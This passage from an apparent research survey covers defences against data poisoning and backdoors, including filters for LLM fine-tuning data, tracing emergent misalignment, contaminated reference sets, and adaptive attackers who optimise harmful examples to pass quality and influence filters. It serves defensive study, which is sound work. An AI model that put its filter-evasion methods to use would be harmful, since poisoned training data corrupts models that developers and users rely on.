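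### Whether the poisons are too easy to find

The "TY" test is easy in one respect, because every poisoned prompt begins with the same unusual token, and so does the prompt that produced the bad output. A defender could probably find the poisons by searching the training data for words from that prompt. RepT's near-perfect score shows that it can find examples that share a trigger and a type of response, but not that it can distinguish the examples that caused the behaviour from similar ones.

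A backdoor works only if the poisons have something in common with the inputs that trigger it, so a fair test needs clean examples that also contain the trigger. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions and planted a backdoor that worked only when a trigger appeared in a particular context. They included decoys that had the same trigger in other contexts and kept their correct answers. The backdoor succeeded on 80.9% of the prompts intended to activate it.

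| Ranking method | AUPRC | Share of decoys flagged |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn, using the score of the answer token | 0.872 | 0.1% |
| TracIn, using the loss on the whole response | 0.481 | 2.9% |
| Representation similarity | 0.492 | 21.2% |
| Random | 0.105 | 10.2% |

Representation similarity flagged decoys about twice as often as a random ranking. It found some poisons, but its AUPRC varied widely between the three training runs (standard deviation 0.28). The best gradient-based ranking almost never flagged a decoy. When the researchers removed the top 10% of that ranking and retrained, the attack success rate fell to about 5%, with little change in accuracy on clean questions.

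TracIn improved so much because it measured the model's raw score for the answer token instead of the usual average loss over the whole response. Most of the response explains the answer, while the backdoor changes the answer itself. The raw score probably also helps with the low-loss problem. As the model's confidence in its answer grows, the gradient of the loss on a bad output shrinks but the gradient of the raw score does not, so later checkpoints still contribute to the influence estimate.

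Even with the answer score, three other gradient-based methods reached an AUPRC of only about 0.2. One of them, GradSim, uses only the finished model, in which well-learned poisons have small gradients. The best measure also depended on the type of bad data. When Li and colleagues corrupted the explanations instead of the answers, GradSim had an AUPRC of 0.596 with the loss on the explanation and 0.242 with a measure based on the answer.

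The decoys help explain why earlier studies favoured representations. Representation similarity works well when poisons share a topic or wording that clean data lacks, but comparing prompts cannot detect a difference that lies in the answer. In the same paper's image test, which randomly changed 20% of CIFAR-10 labels, representation similarity had an AUPRC of 0.216, barely above the 0.198 of a random ranking. TracIn reached 0.602 using the raw score for the correct label.

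RepT might do better than plain representation similarity on the decoys, because the second half of its signature depends on the response. Li and colleagues found that adding label and output information back into representation similarity closed much of its gap with gradient-based methods. But their main comparison did not include RepT, so RepT's near-perfect results still come from tests without decoys.

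### Bad outputs that look nothing like their cause

Some training data changes a model's behaviour on subjects the data never mentions. For example, fine-tuning a language model on insecure code can make it give harmful advice in ordinary conversation, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In such cases, searching the training data for words and topics from the bad output is little help in finding the cause.

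In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tried to trace this effect with gradients. They collected harmful answers that two misaligned models had given to questions unrelated to programming. They then scored 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones by the average similarity of their gradients to those of the harmful answers. The AUROC for separating insecure from secure examples was 0.865 for a Mistral model and 0.604 for a Qwen model, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

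These scores are much lower than those in the backdoor tests, and a filter based on the Qwen ranking would remove many secure examples. But the task is much harder, and the Mistral result is good evidence that gradients can connect training data with behaviour that does not resemble it. Both groups of examples were code, so the ranking could not succeed just by separating code from conversation.

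In the same paper, Reddy and colleagues applied the idea to a full dataset without planted errors: Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 examples for training chat models. They compared each example's gradient with those of known unsafe responses from another dataset. By using only the last four blocks of the network and compressing the gradients, they processed the whole collection in about an hour on eight H100 processors. They then removed the 20% of examples whose gradients aligned most closely with those of the unsafe responses and fine-tuned several models on the rest. This reduced the success rate of GCG, an automated jailbreak attack, by up to 22% compared with training on the full data. It also worked better than filtering with a language model as judge, and the models largely kept or improved their abilities.

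The unsafe responses came from elsewhere, so a defender with a suitable reference model could use this filter before first fine-tuning a model on the collection. However, the filter removes about 188,000 examples, most of which look harmless. They include arithmetic word problems and failed attempts to use software tools. Nobody has labelled the truly harmful examples in Tulu 3, so the experiment cannot give a precision or recall. Models trained on the filtered data were safer, so the group as a whole was worth removing, but many of the removed examples may have done no harm.

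## Tests with contaminated reference data and adaptive attackers

Most of the filters described so far compare the training data with something the defender trusts, usually a clean validation set. A defender who gathers all their data from the web may have to choose that set from the same suspect data. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect of a few bad points in the validation set and proposed a way to keep them out.

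### A few bad reference images

Researchers tested five defences that rely on a small set of trusted images, first with a clean set and then with some poisoned or mislabelled images mixed in.

| Defence and measure | Bad reference images | Result with a clean set | Result with the bad images | Guessing or no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector: share of poisons caught | 1 in 100 | 99.95% | 3.11% | 50% |
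| MNTD: AUROC for recognising backdoored models | 10 in 1,000 | 99.92% | 62.78% | 50% |
| Neural Cleanse: attack success after repair | 30 in 1,000 | 18.83% | 62.67% | 97.4% |
| I-BAU: attack success after repair | 8 in 1,000 | 12.58% | 81.82% | 97.4% |
| MW-Net: accuracy after training on noisy labels | 20 in 100 | 91.18% | 81.84% | 69.99% |

The frequency detector looks for traces of a trigger in an image's frequency spectrum. One poisoned image among 100 made it far worse than guessing, probably because it learned from that image that the trigger was normal. MW-Net was much less affected, losing about nine points of accuracy when a fifth of its reference images had wrong labels. It is also the closest of the five to data valuation, because it learns a weight for each training example by checking the model against the reference images.

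None of the five computes a data value, but the formulas for two valuation methods show how contamination would affect them. In the KAIROS example, poisons had a similarity of 0.7 to one another and 0.5 to everything else. If the validation set also contains poisons, the gap between clean and poisoned scores is 0.2 times the difference between the poisoned shares of the training and validation sets. If 3% of the training set and 1% of the validation set are poisoned, the gap is a third smaller than it would be with a clean validation set. If the defender draws the validation set at random from the training data, the two shares are about equal and the gap disappears.

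For KNN-Shapley, one bad validation image cancels roughly one good one at the same distance. For example, a poisoned ship labelled "airplane" might rank 500th among the neighbours of 99 clean validation ships and of one bad validation ship with the same false label. It would lose about 0.002 on each clean ship and gain about 0.002 on the bad one, so its average score would stay clearly negative. A bad validation image can do more harm when the features capture the trigger, because it then lies right beside the poisons. Like the stray abstract image in the watermark example, it can cancel almost the whole penalty of a lone poison. A batch of 1,000 poisons would share that gain, so each would get only about 0.001.

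### Picking clean points with automated scores

Zeng and colleagues next tested whether five existing scores that need no trusted data could find a clean reference set. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by each score and kept the 100 least suspicious images from every class. The table gives the share of images kept from the attacked class that were clean. They call this share precision, although it describes the images the filter keeps, not the ones it flags.

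| Score | Cats relabelled "dog" | Narcissus (clean-label backdoor) | Poison Frogs (feature collision) | BadNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 83.3% | 90% | 90% | 66.7% |
| Distance from the class's average image | 92% | 90% | 90% | 63% |
| Distance from a class image reconstructed from the model | 93.3% | 0% | 72.7% | 62% |
| Spectral filtering | 82.7% | 94% | 87% | 76% |
| Early training loss | 69% | 82% | 92.4% | 67% |
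| Self-influence | 72% | 88.3% | 91.7% | 70.3% |

In a larger comparison with twelve attacks on the same dataset, 25 of the 60 results were worse than random choice. One of the 60 cannot be right, since it implies that 147% of the kept images were poisoned. Self-influence did worse than random on seven of the twelve attacks, though it kept no poisons on one clean-label backdoor. Computing it took about seven hours on one graphics processor, including training a pilot model. Computing the distance from the average image took ten seconds, and this score did worse than random on only two attacks.

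The self-influence result depends on which end of the ranking counts as suspicious. Zeng and colleagues define a point's suspicion as the negative of its influence-function value, and they keep the points with the lowest suspicion. The influence formula they cite has a minus sign in front, unlike the one given earlier. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) also uses the version with the minus sign. With a convex loss, this version never gives a point a positive influence on itself. Taking the negative makes the value positive again, so high self-influence, or strong memorisation, counted as suspicious, as is usual for finding label errors. But many versions of the formula leave out the minus sign. If the code used one of those, the test treated low self-influence as suspicious and kept the most memorised images.

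Neither the written description nor the results show whether the experiment kept the most memorised images or, as is usual, the least memorised. Relabelled cats made up 28% of the kept "dog" images but only 16.7% of the class. Keeping the most memorised images could easily produce that excess, because false labels usually take more memorising than true ones. However, a network trained for 200 epochs also fits many false labels almost perfectly, which shrinks their gradients and could make them look safe under the usual choice. The 72% figure is therefore weak evidence against self-influence as a detector of label errors.

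Whether a high or low score is suspicious also depends on the attack. Mislabelled images tend to be hard to learn, while images with a shared trigger are often easy. The early-loss score flags images with a low loss, on the assumption that poisons are easy to learn. When Zeng and colleagues gave 20% of the images random wrong labels, about 90% of the images that this score kept were mislabelled. A defender who doesn't know which kind of bad point to expect can't choose one rule that works for both.

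### What human inspectors catch

Zeng and colleagues tested whether people do better by hiring 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies. They built 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, poisoned 10% of each set with a different attack, and gave each set to three inspectors. The inspectors saw each image with its label and decided whether it was clean.

Inspectors caught about 92% of the randomly flipped labels and 89% of the poisons that combined a wrong label with an altered image. When the attacker had altered only the image, they missed over 86%, hardly better than the 90% they would have missed by flagging a tenth of the images at random. They also rejected about 9% of the clean images. The figure for flipped labels comes from a single set, which three people inspected. CIFAR-10 images are also only 32 pixels wide, and inspectors might notice more in larger ones.

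Even the good result may not be good enough for a sensitive defence. One poisoned image was enough to undermine the frequency detector. From a set with 100 flipped labels, inspectors with these error rates would pass about 818 clean images and 8 mislabelled ones. A reference set of 100 images drawn from those would contain at least one mislabelled image about 64% of the time.

### Splitting off a clean subset

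Meta-Sift relies on the fact that a model trained only on clean data makes large errors on poisoned data. It looks for the split that makes this error as large as possible:

$$\max_{B} \sum_{z \notin B} L(\theta_B, z) \qquad \text{where} \qquad \theta_B = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{z \in B} L(\theta, z)$$

Here $B$ is the part of the data that should turn out clean, and $\theta_B$ is the model trained on it. $B$ must contain the same number of images from each class and at least half of the data.

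Trying every split is impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to belong in $B$. A small network calculates the weight from the image's loss. The method first makes one ordinary pass through the data. In a second pass, it alternates between training the classifier with the current weights and adjusting the weights to raise the loss on the images left out. It repeats this with five pairs of networks, shows them randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copies of each image, and averages the weights. The images with the highest averages in each class form the reference set.

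The 1,000 images that Meta-Sift selected contained no poisons under any attack in the comparison, whether on CIFAR-10, traffic signs, celebrity faces or three ten-class subsets of ImageNet. Most of the attacks had one target class, so only 100 of the 1,000 CIFAR-10 images could have been poisoned, but the older scores often failed on those 100. The selected images also worked well in other defences. On traffic signs with a BadNets backdoor, I-BAU reduced attack success to 10.7% with Meta-Sift's images and 12.6% with images known to be clean, but only to 96.6% with a random selection.

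The selection stays clean only up to about 5% of the dataset across the attacks tested. That would be enough for the 300 validation points in the KAIROS experiments, but not for the 10,000 that LAVA used with 50,000 training images. The method also favours images that remain easy to classify after cropping and blurring. A valuation filter that used these images as its validation set would probably undervalue rare clean examples, although Zeng and colleagues did not test this combination.

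Meta-Sift assumes that poisoned images make up less than half of each class. It selected only clean images when the poisoned share was 40%. At 50%, between 12% and 32% of the selected images were poisoned.

Zeng and colleagues also tried two attackers who knew the method and had all the data. One disguised the poisons to pass a model trained on clean data, and the other disguised them to pass already trained copies of Meta-Sift. Given the second disguise, those copies selected only poisons for the target class. But the defender trains new copies on the disguised data, and these again selected no poisons. This is a good reason to train a scoring model only after contributors have submitted their data.

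However, the disguises often weakened the attacks. The Narcissus backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to below 10%, so Meta-Sift's success against it is only weak evidence that it would succeed against a working attack. BadNets is a better test because it still succeeded about 90% of the time after either disguise.

### Attacks that only hide data

An attacker can also mislead a model by deleting selected entries from a table and leaving the rest unchanged. This may still be possible when contributors protect each value with a cryptographic signature. In *Exploiting the Data Gap*, Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues (2024) study an attacker who does this to make an analyst conclude that an important variable has no effect. The attack counts as successful if the variable's average p-value rises above 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

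They tested two valuation filters against this attack. Each time, the analyst filled the missing values with their column's average, scored the completed rows and discarded the lowest-valued ones. KNN-Shapley screened a California housing dataset in which the attacker had hidden about 40% of the median income values. After the analyst discarded 30% of the rows, income became significant again. LAVA screened a wine-quality dataset with missing alcohol values. Even after the analyst discarded half of the rows, the p-value for alcohol was still close to 0.1.

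Koyuncu and colleagues call the defences ineffective, although KNN-Shapley passed the test they set. Their better argument is that the model's coefficients on the housing data remained six to seven times closer to the attacker's target than to the true values. Even a small effect can be statistically significant in a large dataset, so the analyst would learn that income matters but would probably still underestimate its effect.

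The attacker had not designed the attack to evade either filter. The filters did poorly because the damage comes from the pattern of gaps across many rows, and deleting rows doesn't restore the hidden values. Each method was tested on only one dataset, so the results don't show which is more robust.

### Contributors who raise their own scores

When payment depends on data values, contributors have a reason to manipulate them. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, tested a market that pays equally for the 100 training points that most influence each validation point. Their attacker makes small changes to real images without changing their labels. One version of the attack requires knowing what kind of data the developer uses, and the other requires only the ability to query an earlier model.

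In one experiment with handwritten digits, the attacker used the first version and supplied 3.5% of the training data. The attacker's share of the payments changed. TRAK is an influence method that uses a simplified version of the model.

| Scoring method | Share with original images | Share with altered images | New share relative to old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Shapley | 1.5% | 4.4% | 286% |
| Influence functions | 5.0% | 10.0% | 202% |
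| TRAK | 3.9% | 9.4% | 239% |

Under Data Shapley, the attacker started with less than half of a proportional share and ended with slightly more than a proportional share. The largest increase in the main experiments was for influence functions on a larger digit dataset, where the attacker's share rose to 644% of its original value. Random changes of the same size hardly affected the payments there.

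The query-based attack makes an image slightly harder for the model to classify, which lengthens the image's gradient and often raises its influence. The same change could help a poisoned point escape a filter that removes low-value points, but it would make the point easier to find with a filter that removes points with unusually high influence. The experiments counted only how often the attacker's points reached the top 100, so they do not measure how many would escape a filter that removes the lowest-ranked points. They also did not test GAS, which ignores gradient length and might resist this attack.

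The party that computes the scores can manipulate them too. Yadav and colleagues left the training data unchanged but trained a different model, with similar accuracy, that gave chosen images more influence. On a dataset of pet photographs, they could move 88% of the chosen images to first place in the influence ranking while losing at most three percentage points of accuracy, and 94% without that limit. They also prove that the influence of some points cannot be manipulated this way. A defender who outsources screening would need to check how the provider trained the pilot model, since the model's accuracy would be a poor sign of manipulation.

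Other manipulations exploit how the Shapley value divides credit among players. Suppose contributor A has two data points, contributor B has one, and any of the three alone gives a model the full utility of 1. If each contributor counts as one player, they receive 1/2 each. If A registers a second company and gives it one of the points, there are three players with 1/3 each, and A receives 2/3 in total. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) calls this a shell company attack. It proposes valuing every data point separately and adding up the values for each group, which gives A 2/3 whether or not A splits up. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) considers a wider range of false identities, including contributors who submit paraphrases of the same data.

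*Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (2025) considers participants who keep their own data and help train models on request. Leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf values are weighted sums of the utilities of different subsets, so a participant can raise its value by helping more with subsets that have positive weights and less with those that have negative weights. A defender who holds all the data and trains the models alone doesn't face this problem.

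### Attackers who know the filter

Well before most of these valuation methods appeared, researchers showed that attackers can design poisons to pass a filter. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, developed three attacks that evaded a range of anomaly detectors, including ones based on nearest neighbours and training loss. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error of an email spam filter from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. Many older attacks, which were not designed to evade defences, failed against the same detectors.

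*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) traces such failures to the assumption that poisons lie far from clean data. Attackers can violate this assumption by optimising the poisons or placing them close to one another. LAVA depends on a similar assumption. KNN-Shapley and other performance-based scores have some protection against attacks like those of Koh and colleagues, because points that raise the error on normal data should have low values, but backdoors and targeted poisons don't need to raise that error much.

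Language-model developers often choose fine-tuning data by its apparent quality, so attackers can target quality scores instead of data values. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026), quality filters removed many openly harmful examples. The researchers then optimised harmful examples to score highly for quality while keeping their effect. Over 90% of these survived a filter that discarded 90% of the data, whereas random selection would have kept about 10%. The filters measured quality rather than data value, but the poison got through in the same way, by ranking highly.

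*Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (2026) comes closer to data valuation because the selectors it attacks include LESS, which uses influence. The attacker is a data supplier who adapts harmful examples to score well, so that they take up as much of the selection budget as possible. The supplier can't change the selector or see its final choices, but can score candidates in advance with the selector or a close copy.

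None of these tests includes an attack on KNN-Shapley, LAVA or Data-OOB used as a poison filter. The published poison detection rates for these three methods were therefore measured against attackers who didn't try to evade them, and a defender should expect lower rates against attackers who do. In the earlier example of a backdoor that needs 250 surviving poisons, a drop in the filter's recall from 80% to 40% would cut the number of poisons the attacker must plant from 1,250 to about 417. The rates for random label errors don't have this problem, because careless annotators don't adapt to the filter.

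Published attack success rates can also be too low. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) points out that researchers usually choose at random which training examples to poison. An attacker who chooses carefully can succeed much more often with the same number of examples, so a test with random choices can seriously underestimate the worst case. The poisons that a filter misses might also be more effective than average if the attacker selected them both to evade the filter and to make the attack succeed.

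### Secret data, combined scores and guarantees

The attackers studied by Wang, Deng and colleagues could adjust their data to a defender's validation set without seeing the exact set. They needed only similar data or the predictions of an earlier model, so hiding the validation set did not stop them.

Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, found that keeping the validation set secret protects against some attacks more than others. In their experiments, five participants trained a joint model, and one submitted manipulated model updates after seeing everyone else's. The attacker needed the full validation set to raise its own score, but only 1% to 3% of it to lower a rival's, so a small leak would be enough to make an honest contributor look bad. These scores rate whole participants, so a filter that scores individual training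 points might respond differently.

*SAGE* (2026) compares training images with examples that inspectors verified, after the attack, as clean or poisoned. The attacker can't know which examples the inspectors will pick, but can still try to make the poisons unlike one another, so that finding some doesn't help find the rest. *SAGE* leaves tests of such attacks to future work.

Combining several scores forces an attacker to evade all of them at once. *TraceGuard* (2026) tests this approach on image-text pairs, including against attackers who know how the filter works. Two of the adapted attacks still failed after filtering, with success rates of 4% to 9% and below 1%. Adapting a third attack, TGB, made it harder to detect without weakening it. In some tests of the adapted TGB attack, the average attack success rate was higher for models trained on the filtered data than for models trained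 on all the data. These results varied a lot between training runs, but they show that a combined filter can also fail.

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) also weakens the case for combining defences. Its attacks balance damage against a general measure of how detectable the poisons are, and evade several types of defence at once. BayesClean, a defence proposed in the same paper, works better than earlier defences against these attacks.

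Certified defences offer a mathematical guarantee instead of a detection rate. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, cites one for nearest-neighbour classifiers. The basic argument is short. Suppose the winning label has $a$ votes among the $K$ nearest neighbours and the runner-up has $b$. Each training point that an attacker adds or alters can take at most one vote from the winner and give one to the runner-up. The prediction is therefore safe from $e$ poisons as long as

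$$a - e > b + e, \qquad \text{or} \qquad e < \frac{a-b}{2}$$

A unanimous vote among $K=5$ neighbours guarantees the prediction against two poisons. A guarantee against 250 would need a $K$ of at least 501 and an almost unanimous vote. Similar reasoning applies to an ensemble of models trained on separate parts of the data, because each poison can affect only one model's vote. These certificates protect a prediction without identifying any poisons, so they do not guarantee the recall of a data-valuation filter.

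*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) tries to guarantee detection, arguing that poisoning strong enough to work must leave a difference that a statistical test can find. The researchers tried their test on the Witches' Brew attack with CIFAR-10 images, training 100 pairs of clean and poisoned models. The attack succeeded in 35% of the trials. The test detected the attack and left enough clean data to train a model.
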